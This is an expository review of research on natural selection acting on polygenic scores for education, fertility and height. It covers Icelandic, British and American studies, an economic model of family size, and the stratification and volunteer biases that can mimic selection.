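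Selection on the education score reduces schooling by about one week per generation. After correcting for the score's imprecision, Beauchamp estimated a loss of 1.3 months from selection among women (interval roughly 0.5 to 2.1) and 1.5 months from selection among men (roughly 0.3 to 2.9). The breeder's equation gives a similar result for women. Weighting women by their number of children lowers their average schooling by 0.3 years, and multiplying this by a heritability of 0.4 gives a loss of 1.4 months. The same calculation for men gives only 0.7 months.

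Actual schooling rose by 6.2 years between Americans born in 1876 and those born in 1951, or about two years per generation, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Natural selection reduces years of schooling among Americans* (2016). That is about 16 times faster than the corrected estimate of selection, which is a reduction of 1.5 months per generation. At that rate, selection would take eight generations, or about 200 years, to remove one year of schooling, rather than the roughly 35 generations given in the post.

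Environmental change has also affected test scores more than selection has. In a sample of 1,577 Icelanders, an education score one standard deviation higher was associated with 3.8 more IQ points. Kong and colleagues calculate that the decline they observed in this score would lower average IQ by 0.04 points per decade, or by 0.3 if the rest of the genetic component declines in the same way. Measured IQ rose by about 3 points per decade in the mid-twentieth century, ten times the larger estimate, though they had no data on whether it rose that fast in Iceland.

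### Correcting for a noisy score

A polygenic score understates selection because it measures a person's genetic tendency toward education imprecisely. The scan behind it estimates thousands of tiny effects with error and misses many variants, so some people score higher or lower than their genes warrant. As a result, the difference in family size between high and low scorers is smaller than the difference between people whose genetic tendencies really are high or low.

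Suppose the heritability of schooling is 0.25 and the score explains 0.04 of the variation. The correlation between the score and schooling is then √0.04, or 0.2. A perfect genetic score would have a correlation of √0.25, or 0.5. The real score therefore has a correlation of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 with the full genetic component, so people who are one standard deviation above average on the score are only 0.4 above average on the full component. To estimate selection on the full component, researchers divide by 0.4, which is the same as multiplying by 2.5:

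correction factor = √(heritability / variance explained) = √(0.25 / 0.04) = 2.5

A predicted decline of 0.03 standard deviations in the score would become 0.075 in the full component.

The factor is larger when the result is in years of schooling, because a standard deviation of the full component also corresponds to more schooling than a standard deviation of the score. If schooling has a standard deviation of three years, a standard deviation of the score is 0.6 years and a standard deviation of the full component is 1.5 years. The predicted loss then rises from about a week (0.03 × 0.6 years) to about six weeks (0.075 × 1.5 years), a factor of 6.25. Beauchamp therefore multiplied by the ratio of heritability to explained variance rather than its square root.

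For Iceland, Kong and colleagues assumed that genes account for 30 percent of the variation in schooling. The factor is then √(30/3.74), or 2.8, and the decline in the full genetic component is 0.028 standard deviations per decade.

Both corrections assume that the genetic influences missed by the score are related to family size in the same way as those it captures. Kong and colleagues tested this with a weaker score, built by dropping 111,349 British participants from the scan. It explained 2.52 percent of the variation and predicted a decline of 0.0085 per decade. The stronger score predicted a decline 1.22 times as fast, as the square-root rule predicts. But the test covers only the step from 2.5 to 3.7 percent, while the correction extends the rule to 30 percent.

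Rare variants are a reason to doubt that the rule holds that far. In the UK Biobank study of damaging mutations, carriers had less education and fewer children. If such variants make up much of the missing genetic component, selection on that component favours education, and the corrected estimate of the decline is too large.

The two quantities in the formula are also uncertain. Beauchamp used a heritability of 0.40, but estimates vary substantially between countries. The explained variance can also vary between birth cohorts. *Genetic associations with education have increased and are patterned by socioeconomic context* compares Britons born in 1946, 1958 and 1970. It found that an education score predicted schooling better in the later groups, as the share with a university degree rose from 9 to 31 percent. The correction for the same score would therefore depend on when people went to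 school.

According to a meta-analysis quoted in The Infinitesimal's *No, heritability will not tell you anything about education policy*, only about 30 percent of the predictive power of a score like the Icelandic one comes from direct effects of a person's own genes. Much of the rest comes from the environment, including the homes that parents with high scores provide. The variants in the Icelandic score became rarer regardless of why they predict schooling. But if their direct effects are smaller than the score's weights imply, their decline would reduce schooling by less than calculated.

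### What "selected against" means

Selection against these variants means that, in certain societies during the twentieth century, people who carried more of them had fewer children. The variants did not necessarily cause the smaller families. A variant that is more common in towns, where families are small, would show the same correlation even if it had no effect on reproduction. It would still become rarer, but only while townspeople had fewer children.

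Selection on education-linked variants does not establish that selection acts on education itself. Gao (2024), in *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations*, concludes that current methods can at best detect selection on variants associated with a trait. Gao describes one analysis of genetically correlated traits that attributed the apparent selection on education to selection on other traits. Evidence from Icelandic women who left school after ten years also suggests this, since differences in schooling could not explain their differences in family size.

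Higher fitness also doesn't imply greater worth or a better life. In Iceland, people with higher genetic scores for education tended to live longer, smoke less and have healthier blood fats, but also to have fewer children. Carriers of one variant associated with less schooling, which marks an inverted stretch of chromosome 17, tend to have more children and to have them earlier, so they are fitter by the usual definition.

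### Other countries and earlier millennia

Outside Iceland, evidence of change between birth cohorts is less clear. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) found that the averages of several scores in a British sample shifted by about 5 percent of a standard deviation over 30 years of births, or about 0.017 standard deviations per decade. This is close to the Icelandic rate, but emigration or sample bias could also explain the shift. In the United States, Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, again found selection against education-linked scores. Mikhailova notes that researchers know little about directional selection in African and Asian populations.

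Records of schooling and family size cannot fill these gaps. In Iceland, selection acted against the score even though men with more schooling did not have fewer children. Estonian men with more education had more children from the 1950s birth cohorts onwards, but this does not establish that selection there favoured education-linked variants in men. Only DNA from Estonians could show the direction of selection there.

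The direction of this selection has probably changed over a longer period. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. Over the last 10,000 years, combinations of variants that now predict better cognitive performance became more common, raising the average score by roughly one standard deviation. That is an average of 0.001 standard deviations per decade, a tenth of the recent Icelandic rate and in the opposite direction. The Icelandic and ancient DNA scores are not identical, and Akbari and colleagues caution that effects measured in industrial societies may not reveal which traits were useful in the past. Still, a reversal would fit Kong and colleagues' view that the direction and strength of this selection depend on social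 conditions.

### The effect on family size

The Icelandic decline is a genetic step toward re-adaptation, because variants associated with later births and smaller families are becoming rarer, but its effect on birth rates is tiny. Averaged over women and men, a score one standard deviation lower is associated with 0.07 more children, so a decline of 0.010 per decade would add only 0.002 children per person in 30 years. Correcting for noise multiplies both the decline and the effect on family size by 2.8, which raises the gain to about 0.017. At that pace, closing the ten women's gap of 0.5 children would take about 30 generations, or 900 years. Selection on variants unrelated to education could speed this up, but the estimate may already be too fast, because it assumes that the whole association with family size is genetic and stays constant.

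The strength of selection may not stay constant, because selection in Iceland depended on births to very young parents. Where hardly anyone has a child before 22, people with low scores lose most of their fertility advantage. The American estimates may show selection weakening already. For women and men together, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 4.7 percent fewer children among those born from 1931 to 1941, but only 0.8 percent fewer among those born from 1948 to 1953. The second estimate has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

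## British and American parents, and why selection differs between groups

In Iceland, selection against education-linked variants came entirely from births to very young parents. In Britain, it also varies with income, schooling and whether people live with a partner. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) proposes an economic explanation for these differences.

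They calculated polygenic scores for 33 traits, from height to depression, for 409,629 white British members of UK Biobank. Among the 348,595 who were old enough to have finished having children, they compared the scores with how many children each person had relative to the average. After they reweighted the volunteers to match the wider population, 23 of the scores were significantly associated with family size.

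The education score had the strongest association with number of children. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 3.0 percent fewer children, much as in Iceland and the United States. People with higher scores for cognitive ability had 1.4 percent fewer. Higher scores for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) went with 2.6 percent more children, for taking up smoking with 2.3 percent more, and for body mass index with 1.8 percent more. By the Robertson–Price identity, the average ADHD score should rise by 0.026 standard deviations per generation.

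Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui also studied the previous generation by asking people how many siblings they had. They gave large families less weight to avoid counting them several times. The same scores tended to go with larger families in both generations. Effect sizes are harder to compare, because all the parents had at least one child. When the researchers left childless people out of the younger generation, most of the effects shrank, by a median of 41 percent. Much of this selection therefore acts through whether people have any children at all.

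People from larger families had slightly larger families themselves, with a correlation of 0.1. A heritability of 0.2 would produce that correlation even if upbringing had no effect.

### Stronger selection among the poor

The median difference in the strength of selection between the lowest and highest income groups was 595 percent, so a typical score had about seven times as large an effect among the poorest. The difference was 249 percent between people who left education earliest and latest, and 281 percent between people living without and with a partner. These ratios are large partly because the effects in the better-off groups are close to zero. The absolute effects are small in every group. Among people who left school before 16, an ADHD score one standard deviation higher went with about 0.05 more children, according to *The natural selection paper, part 1*, a blog post by Hugh-Jones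 on an earlier version of the study.

Selection concentrated among poorer people also widens genetic differences between income groups. The correlation between children's education scores and their parents' household income was 0.163, but it would have been 0.141 if every household had had the same number of children.

Selection differed most by the age at which women had their first child. Among the third of mothers who started youngest, those with high ADHD scores had more children, but high scorers who started later had fewer. Across all 33 scores, the effects in the youngest and oldest thirds had a correlation of −0.83. When the researchers held age at first birth constant, the effects of 18 scores changed sign, and women with higher scores for education had more children.

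A higher score can be associated with more children among mothers who start having children at the same age, but with fewer children overall. Suppose that mothers who start at 20 have 2.5 children if their education score is low and 2.6 if it is high, and that mothers who start at 30 have 1.7 and 1.8. If 60 percent of low scorers and 40 percent of high scorers start at 20, and the rest start at 30, low scorers average 2.18 children and high scorers 2.12.

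Education-linked variants do not necessarily cause women to have more children once they have started, because the scores also affect when women start. A woman with a high ADHD score who has her first child at 32 has started unusually late for her score. Whatever delayed her, such as poor health or trouble finding a partner, may also limit how many children she has.

### Children as a cost in time

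The economist Gary Becker developed the economic theory of fertility from 1960 to explain why rich people have fewer children than poor people, although they buy more of almost everything else. He argued that children take time as well as money. Higher pay makes a child easier to afford (the income effect), but it also makes time off work more expensive, because a parent gives up a higher wage for each hour spent with the child (the substitution effect).

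Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui apply the theory to genes through human capital, meaning the skills and traits that raise a person's earnings. In the simplest version of their model, a person has one unit of time and can earn a wage W. Each child takes up a share b of that time, so someone with N children has an income of Y = (1 − bN)W. People choose the number of children that maximises

U = u(Y) + aN

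Here a is the strength of the wish for children, and u(Y) is the satisfaction that income brings, which rises more and more slowly as income grows. An extra child adds a and takes away bWu′(Y), the value of the lost earnings. If the wage rises slightly, the net benefit of an extra child changes in proportion to

−bu′(Y) − bYu″(Y)

The first term, the substitution effect, is negative. The second, the income effect, is positive because u″ is negative, which means that the more people earn, the less they miss the lost pay.

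Which effect is larger depends on how quickly extra income matters less to people as they earn more. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui represent this rate by σ, and in their function the two effects add up to −b(1 − σ)/Y^σ. At σ = 1 they cancel, so pay has no effect on family size. If σ is a little below 1, higher pay reduces the number of children, but by less as income grows.

With a = 0.4, b = 0.25 and σ = 0.7, two children use up half of a person's time, and the model gives 1.96 children at a wage of 1, 1.25 at a wage of 2 and 0.73 at a wage of 3. The first wage increase lowers family size by 0.71 and the second by 0.52, so a variant that raises earnings should reduce family size most among people who earn little.

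The model also predicts stronger selection among single parents, because a child takes up more of their time. A longer version, in which people first decide how long to study, predicts weaker selection among the well educated and among those who have children late. It predicts the reversal among older mothers only if children take money as well as time.

All of this fits the British data, but that is weak evidence for the theory because Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui built the model to explain patterns they had already found. They also focused on values of σ below 1 partly because those values match the patterns best.

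### How much of the effect runs through education

If earning power links genes to family size, genetic scores that go with higher earnings should also go with fewer children. This pattern was clear across the 33 scores, whether the researchers measured earning power by education or by the typical pay for a person's first job.

The researchers then estimated how much of each score's effect on number of children came through schooling. They multiplied the score's effect on the age at which people left education by the effect of that age on number of children, with the score held constant. For ADHD, schooling accounted for 0.0054 of the total effect of 0.0262, or 21 percent. Across the 22 scores with a significant effect through schooling, the share ranged from 5 percent for extraversion to 41 percent for body fat, with a median of 25 percent.

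Three quarters of a typical effect therefore arises in some other way. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui point out that the age at which people leave education is a crude measure of human capital. In the earlier version, which Hugh-Jones describes in *The natural selection paper, part 2*, controlling for earnings as well as education left almost none of the effects significant. But earnings were measured as household income in middle age, which depends partly on whether people had cut back on work to raise children, so controlling for them may remove too much of the effect.

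A comparison of siblings gives the theory less support. Among 31,169 people from 17,161 sibling groups, none of the scores had a significant effect on family size, and the effects were about 70 percent smaller than in the whole sample. If education were an important route from genes to family size, controlling for it should have changed the effects, but most barely changed. The sibling sample is small for effects of this size, but the drop suggests that much of the association comes from differences between families rather than from people's own genes. Only the part caused by people's own genes would make families larger in later generations.

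Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui also tested whether the scores simply reflect a taste for risk. Controlling for risk attitude left the effects almost unchanged, with a median ratio of 0.98. But the measure of risk attitude was a single yes-or-no question, and the scan of age at first birth attributed most of the genetic variance in that trait to impulsive and risk-taking behaviour. Risk-taking probably matters more than this test suggests, at least for the timing of births.

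### The American test

Hugh-Jones and Edwards tested the theory on data not used to develop it. They analyzed 68 polygenic scores for 8,827 white Americans in the Health and Retirement Study. Participants also reported how many siblings and grandchildren they had, which gave the researchers data on three generations.

The link with education held in all three generations. Scores associated with more schooling were also associated with fewer children. The correlation between the two sets of effects was −0.83 in the respondents' own generation, −0.32 in their parents' and −0.43 in their children's. The intervals for the parents and children were wide, and the parents' only just excluded zero. The respondents' parents had their children before the American welfare programmes of the 1960s, so those programmes cannot have created the pattern.

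The predicted differences between groups were less clear. For each of the 68 scores, Hugh-Jones and Edwards checked whether selection was stronger in the group where the theory predicts it should be. By chance alone, about 34 scores would match the prediction.

| Group with stronger predicted selection | Britain: median difference from the comparison group | United States: scores with stronger selection, out of 68 (95% interval) |
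|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 595% | 49 (41–57) |
| No partner (Britain) or unmarried (US) | 281% | 43 (35–51) |
| Less education | 249% | 33 (20–46) |
| Younger at first birth | Effects reversed among older mothers | 42 (30–54) |

Only the results for income and marriage are distinguishable from chance. The American sample is far smaller, but Hugh-Jones and Edwards argue that it would still have revealed differences as large as the British ones. They suggest that class differences in the United States may partly follow racial lines, which a white sample would miss, or that Americans' interest in extra income may decline more slowly. They concede that any theory in which educated people have fewer children would predict the part they confirmed. The economic theory reasonably explains why selection is stronger among people with low incomes, but it does not warrant much confidence beyond that.

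These two studies do not support the suggestion in Beauchamp's figures that selection on education was weakening among later-born Americans. For 44 of the 68 scores, effects were larger among Americans born after 1942, though the interval just includes an even split. Eight of the British scores had significantly stronger effects among people born after 1950.

Hugh-Jones and Edwards also estimated how far selection changes the traits themselves. After correcting for noise in the score, they put the genetic change in cognitive performance at −0.055 standard deviations per generation. Only part of the variation in test results is genetic, so they multiplied this by the square root of the heritability:

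−0.055 × √0.51 = −0.039 standard deviations, or about −0.6 IQ points

The Icelandic estimate was −0.9 points in 30 years. Hugh-Jones and Edwards warn that their figure "can only be considered a guess", because it assumes that heritability, the genes that matter and the environment all stay the same across generations. Ancestry and upbringing may also bias the scores. Cognitive traits do not stand out in their results, and the corrected estimate for self-rated health was larger.

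### Larger families without a stronger wish for them

Selection in Britain and the United States favours variants associated with early births and lower earning power. These variants are becoming more common, which is a very small genetic change toward larger families. A score associated with 3.0 percent fewer children for each standard deviation falls by 0.030 standard deviations per generation, which raises average family size by 0.030 × 3.0, or 0.09 percent. Adding up the same calculation for all 23 significant British scores gives about half a percent, or less than 0.01 children per generation for the ten women. Correcting for noise would raise this figure, while allowing for genes that count toward several scores or using the smaller effects found among siblings would lower it.

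This kind of selection also depends on how societies organise work. If cheap childcare let parents keep most of their earnings, b would fall in the model and high earners would lose less by having children. The variants now associated with larger families would then lose some of their advantage, even though birth rates might rise.

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui considered whether the scores might instead reflect the wish for children (*a* in their model). They found this a poor fit because the British scores had their largest effects among the poor. A stronger wish for children should have its largest effect on high earners, who otherwise have the smallest families. In the numerical example, raising *a* by 10 percent adds 0.26 children at a wage of 1 and 0.42 at a wage of 3.

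That is a good reason to doubt that these 33 scores are linked to fertility mainly through the desire for children. Selection could still act on that desire, which none of the scores was designed to predict. A variant that makes people fonder of babies need not be linked to schooling, smoking or weight.

### Looking for the wish itself

Twin studies can test for a genetic influence on family size that other traits do not explain. Briley, Tropf and Mills (2016), in *What Explains the Heritability of Completed Fertility*, studied 2,606 pairs in the United States and Britain. They measured how far the genetic influences on number of children overlap with those on personality, cognitive ability, schooling and the ages at first marriage and first birth. In both countries the overlap was complete. In the American sample, genes accounted for 30 percent of the variation in number of children. Of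 those 30 percentage points, 17 came from the timing of marriage and first birth alone, 8 from the other traits acting through timing, and 5 from those traits independently of timing.

This seems to rule out a separate effect of wanting children, but the timing measures probably capture that effect, since people who badly want a family may marry and have children sooner. The researchers also had to assign childless people an age at first birth. They used each person's current age, up to a limit of 50 in the American sample and 45 in the British one, so the measure partly records whether people had children at all.

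Agreeableness may be a closer measure of the wish for children. In the American sample, agreeable people were those who described themselves as warm, caring, softhearted, sympathetic and helpful. Genes linked to agreeableness accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in number of children in the United States and 4 percent in Britain, apart from any effect through timing. Genes linked to low conscientiousness accounted for similar shares, which fits the idea that people who plan less carefully have more children. However, the polygenic score for agreeableness was not among the 23 scores with a significant effect in UK Biobank.

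More direct evidence comes from *Biodemographic Modeling of the Links Between Fertility Motivation and Fertility Outcomes* (Miller, Bard and colleagues, 2010), the American study in which genes linked to wanting more children were also linked to having more. It compared young people's answers about wanting children, given between 1979 and 1982, with the number of children they had by 2002. Most of the births came after the answers, so the wish for children is unlikely to be just a result of already having a family. If the genetic link is real, selection favoured a wish for more children in this generation. Genes may also have affected family size through attitudes to the roles of men and women, without changing how much anyone likes children.

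Wanting children is only one step toward having them. In Miller's model, as *Psychological fertility motivations and short-term fertility plans among partnered Chinese adults* describes it, traits lead to desires, desires to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Someone may enjoy babies and want three children, but plan none because they have no partner. Genes could affect any of these steps, so a variant associated with more births may have no effect on how much people want children.

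Researchers could show selection on the desire for children by building a polygenic score for how many children people want before they have any, then testing whether people with higher scores go on to have more. The association should also appear when siblings are compared, since they share an upbringing.

Data on whether births were planned would help to separate the desire for children from impulsiveness, because genetic variants that act through desire should lead mainly to planned births, and those that act through impulsiveness mainly to unplanned ones. Earnings offer another check. Under the economic model, selection on the desire for children should be strongest among high earners, the group in which selection on the British scores was weakest.

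If populations are re-adapting, the average score must have risen between people born in, say, 1940 and those born in 1980, by about as much as its association with family size predicts. A high score should also have made much less difference to family size among women who married before reliable contraception.

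## A height signal that shrank, and the biases that can mimic selection

To test whether a polygenic score has risen over time or differs between populations, researchers need accurate weights for hundreds or thousands of variants. Small errors in those weights can add up to a false sign of natural selection. This happened with height, for several years the clearest example of selection on a trait influenced by many genes.

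### The rise and fall of the evidence

Northern Europeans are taller on average than southern Europeans. From 2012, a series of papers reported that northerners also have higher polygenic scores for height, and that the difference was too large to be chance. Berg and Coop (2014), in *A Population Genetic Signal of Polygenic Adaptation*, examined 161 height variants in 52 populations and found that the scores followed winter climate more closely than expected. Most of the papers weighted the variants using results from GIANT, a consortium that combined 79 separate scans covering 253,288 people. In 2016 Yair Field and colleagues added evidence that variants for tallness had become more common in Britain over the past 2,000 years.

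Two groups repeated the tests with weights from about 337,000 people of British ancestry in UK Biobank. Both groups included researchers who had worked on the original claims. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, tried four sets of weights based on the new data, and none produced the south–north gradient. Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, measured how much average scores varied among 19 European populations. Random drift alone should give a value of about 18 on their measure. The GIANT weights gave 1,100 and the UK Biobank weights gave 64. With weights from UK Biobank siblings, the excess over drift disappeared.

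The two scans link nearly the same variants to height, and Sohail and colleagues put the genetic correlation between them at 0.94. A very small error in GIANT was enough to create the appearance of strong selection.

### How tiny errors add up

The error was population stratification, which Barton, Hermisson and Nordborg (2019) explain in *Why structure matters* with a classic example. A worldwide genome scan for skill with chopsticks would mostly find variants that are more common in East Asia, even though they have nothing to do with the skill.

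The same thing can happen with height on a much smaller scale. Suppose a scan covers equal numbers of northern and southern Europeans, and that after every statistical correction the northerners are still 0.2 cm taller because they ate better as children. Now take a variant that has no effect on height, one version of which has a frequency of 52 percent in the north and 48 percent in the south. People with more copies are slightly more likely to be northerners, so the scan credits this version with a small effect. The effect is the covariance between copies and height, divided by the variance in the number of copies:

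(0.04 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.008 cm per copy

A bias of 0.008 cm per copy is less than half the standard error in a scan of 250,000 people, so nobody could notice it in a single variant. Northerners carry 0.08 more copies on average, so the bias adds 0.008 × 0.08 = 0.00064 cm to the difference between the northern and southern scores.

These errors don't cancel out over many variants, as random errors largely would, because at every position the scan attributes extra height to whichever version is more common in the north. Over 1,700 variants, about the number that both groups used in their main comparisons, the errors add up to an apparent genetic difference of 1.1 cm, more than five times the 0.2 cm difference that came from food.

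Berg and colleagues found this pattern in the GIANT weights. Genetic variants more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have larger estimated effects on height in GIANT than in UK Biobank. This accounted for only 6 percent of the variation in the differences between the two sets of estimates, but it consistently pushed the scores in one direction.

UK Biobank was less biased than GIANT mainly because its British participants have similar ancestry. When Berg and colleagues analyzed these participants without correcting for ancestry, the gradient still did not appear. When Sohail and colleagues included participants of all ancestries and left out the correction, the bias seen in GIANT returned.

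The British evidence failed for a related reason. Field and colleagues had looked at mutations that occur in only one person in a sample. A variant that has spread recently has had little time to collect such mutations nearby, so a shortage of them suggests selection. But northern Europeans are less genetically diverse and have fewer of these mutations overall, which makes any variant that is common in the north look as if it has spread recently. GIANT also tended to link those variants to greater height. With effect estimates from UK Biobank instead, the correlation between recent spread and height fell from 0.078 to about zero.

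A comparison of about 17,500 pairs of siblings had seemed to confirm the original result. Differences in ancestry between families should not affect such a comparison, but a programming error allowed them to. Berg and colleagues noticed that the evolutionarily older version of a variant seemed to increase height in 1,201 of 1,642 cases, when it should do so in about half. In the corrected data, it did so in 851 of 1,699.

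Some selection for height may still have occurred. Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022), in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, repeated the British test with a much larger set of siblings and found a correlation of 0.012, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.020. That is less than a sixth of the GIANT figure, although having a smaller sample than GIANT also weakens the correlation. They also found a hint of past selection for having more children (P = 0.024). But they tested 25 traits, so one or two P values below 0.05 would be unsurprising even without selection on any of them.

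### What the corrections leave uncorrected

The standard correction uses principal components, the main directions in which people's ancestry varies. One might run roughly from southern to northern Europe. Researchers calculate each person's position along these directions and hold it constant in the scan.

Correction with principal components does not work well when populations have separated only recently. Zaidi and Mathieson (2020), in *Demographic history mediates the effect of stratification on polygenic scores*, simulated genome scans and found that common variants carry too little information about recent history for their principal components to correct for differences between such populations. Rare variants or long shared stretches of DNA can do better, but only for some kinds of environmental difference.

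Adjusting for principal components also largely fails to remove the effects of the home that parents provide and of people choosing partners like themselves. If tall people marry tall people, their children inherit variants for tallness from both sides, and the scan's estimate for each variant includes some of the effect of the others.

Comparing siblings removes most of these problems. If one sister has two copies of a variant and the other has one, researchers check whether the first is taller. The sisters share their family's ancestry, income and region.

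Howe and colleagues did this for 178,076 siblings from 19 studies. Compared with an ordinary scan of the same people, associations with height shrank by 10 percent, those with education by 47 percent and those with age at first birth by 52 percent. Associations with number of children shrank by 67 percent, but the interval runs from 4 to 130 percent, so they may have barely shrunk or may have disappeared. The family-based heritability estimate of 2.7 percent from Young, Erten and colleagues is slightly above the ordinary estimate, which suggests that the true shrinkage is smaller than 67 percent. The evidence on age at first birth is clearer, and about half of its association with these variants seems to come from something other than their direct effects.

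Sibling comparisons can also be biased. If a girl's genes lead her to have a baby early, and her sister follows her example, the comparison misses part of the effect. *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* (Veller and Coop, 2024) shows that genetic confounding can also remain in these comparisons. Children inherit chromosomes in long stretches, so the estimated effect of one variant can include the effects of others on the same chromosome. In humans the error is usually small for one variant, but it can accumulate in a score that combines many. Because sibling samples are small, researchers often choose variants from an ordinary genome-wide scan and use siblings only to re-estimate the effects, so the choice of variants can carry over some of the scan's bias.

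With DNA from both parents, researchers can compare the genetic variants a child inherited with those the parents carried but did not pass on. If both predict the child's schooling equally well, the inherited variants have no direct effect. Siblings' influence on one another cancels out because each child inherits variants independently of the others. Confounding between variants on the same chromosome remains. Many researchers also use the association between schooling and the variants that were not passed on to measure how parents shape their children's environment, but Veller and Coop show that ancestry and partner choice can bias this measure substantially.

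Few studies have genetic data on whole families. *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* (2026) describes one of the largest, a Norwegian cohort of about 230,000 parents and children. The children in the cohort are still too young to have completed their own families.

### Why scores cannot rank populations

Errors correlated with ancestry distort comparisons between populations of different ancestry the most. When Sohail and colleagues replaced the GIANT weights with UK Biobank weights, the ranking of populations by "genetic height" changed, both within Europe and worldwide.

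Such rankings would be invalid even if the weights were unbiased. Most variants in a score only mark a stretch of DNA, and a marker that usually accompanies a height-increasing variant in Britain may not do so in Japan. A variant's effect may also differ between environments. Even a perfectly measured difference in scores would not explain a difference in height, because diet and disease also differ between populations. Barton and colleagues point out that the children of immigrants are often taller than their relatives in the country of origin.

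They add that comparisons within a population are safer but not free of bias, since no natural population is uniform. UK Biobank also has some population structure. The south-to-north genetic gradient within Britain correlates with height in the opposite direction from the gradient in continental Europe.

### Who volunteers

UK Biobank invited more than nine million people, and 5.4 percent took part, according to *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (Schoeler, Speed and colleagues, 2023). The volunteers are healthier and better educated than the public. *Factors associated with sharing e-mail information and mental health survey participation* reports that volunteers with more education and fewer hospital diagnoses were also more likely to stay involved.

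This matters because selection is stronger in some groups than in others. Suppose a score one standard deviation higher goes with 5 percent fewer children among people with little schooling and 1 percent fewer among everyone else, and both groups have the same average score. If each group makes up half of the public, the overall difference is 3 percent. If people with little schooling make up only a quarter of the volunteers, researchers will measure 2 percent.

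Reweighting corrects this by giving volunteers from under-represented groups more weight. In the example, each person with little schooling would count as two people and everyone else as two thirds of a person. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui used weights from van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (*Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, 2024). These weights match volunteers to the eligible public on education, health, employment, location, household size and several other characteristics. They raised the estimated effects of selection by 48 percent on average, so unweighted UK Biobank studies have probably underestimated selection.

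Reweighting works only if volunteers resemble the non-volunteers who match them on these characteristics. Genetic evidence suggests that they differ. In *Studying the genetics of participation using footprints left on the ascertained genotypes*, Benonisdottir and Kong (2023) examined this without DNA from non-volunteers. If a variant makes people more likely to volunteer, it should be especially common in the stretches of DNA that two volunteering siblings share. They compared shared and unshared stretches to build a genetic score for participation, which predicted education and body mass index in other volunteers. The genetic correlation between participation and education was only 0.37, so matching people on schooling leaves much of the genetic tendency to volunteer uncorrected.

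Song, Benonisdottir and colleagues (2025), in *Participation bias in the estimation of heritability and genetic correlation*, found that heritability estimates also tend to be too low when they aren't corrected for participation bias. If that applies to number of children, selection could change family size somewhat faster than the lowest estimates imply.

Comparisons between birth cohorts can also be biased if volunteers from some cohorts are less representative than those from others. Suppose volunteers born in 1940 average 0.10 standard deviations above their generation on an education score, and those born in 1970 average only 0.05 above theirs. The average among volunteers would then fall by 0.05 with no genetic change in the population. That fall is as large as the shifts Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found over 30 years of births.

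### Selection that differs between women and men

Participation also complicates the search for variants that affect men and women differently. Outside the sex chromosomes, every variant should be equally common in girls and boys at conception. Ruzicka, Holman and Connallon (2022), in *Polygenic signals of sex differences in selection in humans*, compared men and women at about a million positions in the genome, using data from 249,021 adults in UK Biobank. On a standard measure, the differences between the sexes were on average about 3 percent larger than expected by chance.

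These differences between the sexes could come from survival, if some variants are more dangerous to one sex, or from volunteering, if some variants make women more likely than men to join. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* attributes them to volunteering, on the grounds that no known biological mechanism could cause them. Ruzicka and colleagues reply that about half of all embryos die before birth, which gives ample opportunity for differences in survival. They conclude that the data cannot separate the two causes.

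Their second test is more informative about fertility. They weighted each adult by number of children and measured how much this shifted each variant's frequency among women and among men. The test measures shifts from the volunteers' own frequencies, so a surplus of carriers among the women cancels out. The shifts differed between the sexes by about 2 percent more than chance would produce.

Ruzicka and colleagues argue that participation bias should not affect this result. That claim is probably too strong, given how much reweighting changes the association between scores and number of children. Participation bias could create a false difference between the sexes if it distorted that association more in one than in the other.

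Most of the variants behind the signal seem to affect family size in the same direction in both sexes, but a smaller group appears to increase it in one sex and reduce it in the other. Selection changes the frequency of variants in this smaller group slowly because the two effects largely cancel out. No single variant reached statistical significance, so the study shows a general pattern without identifying the genes.

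### Will the score change, and is the trait under selection?

These biases undermine different claims. Under the Robertson–Price identity, the average score changes when the score is correlated with number of children, whatever the reason for the correlation.

If northern Europeans had more children than southern Europeans for a generation, a height score with the flawed GIANT weights would rise across Europe as the variants in it changed in frequency. The rise would reflect only an increase in northern ancestry. Height would have played no part in it, and Europeans would not necessarily become taller.

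The prediction that a score will change therefore holds despite stratification and parental influence, at least for one generation. But these biases undermine the claim that selection is acting on the trait, and any forecast of how the trait will respond. Participation bias is more damaging because the correlation among volunteers may differ from the one in the population, in which case even the predicted change in the score is wrong.

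In the sibling results, associations with education shrink by 47 percent within families, which suggests that the fall in the Icelandic score should reduce schooling by only about half as much as its weights imply. This agrees with the estimate that direct effects account for about 30 percent of such a score's predictive power, because predictive power depends on the square of the effect, and the remaining 0.53 squared is 0.28.

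### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

DNA from skeletons lets researchers follow variants through time, and nobody in the sample had to volunteer. But migration has repeatedly replaced or mixed the people of Europe and the Near East, so a variant can become more common because its carriers moved in. Akbari and colleagues dealt with this by measuring how closely each of their 15,836 ancient individuals was related to every other. For each variant they then fitted

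log-odds of the variant = constant + s × time + a term for ancestry

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of one version's frequency to the other's, and s is the strength of selection. The ancestry term allows related people to have similar frequencies. Selection is the explanation only if knowing when people lived improves the prediction after accounting for relatedness.

Adding the ancestry term eliminated the evidence for a trend in the height score, raising the P value from 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹ to 0.21. The correction also removed much of the earlier evidence on single genes. Excluding a cluster of immune genes, previous scans had reported 38 regions, and 20 of these were no longer supported, most of them because of ancestry.

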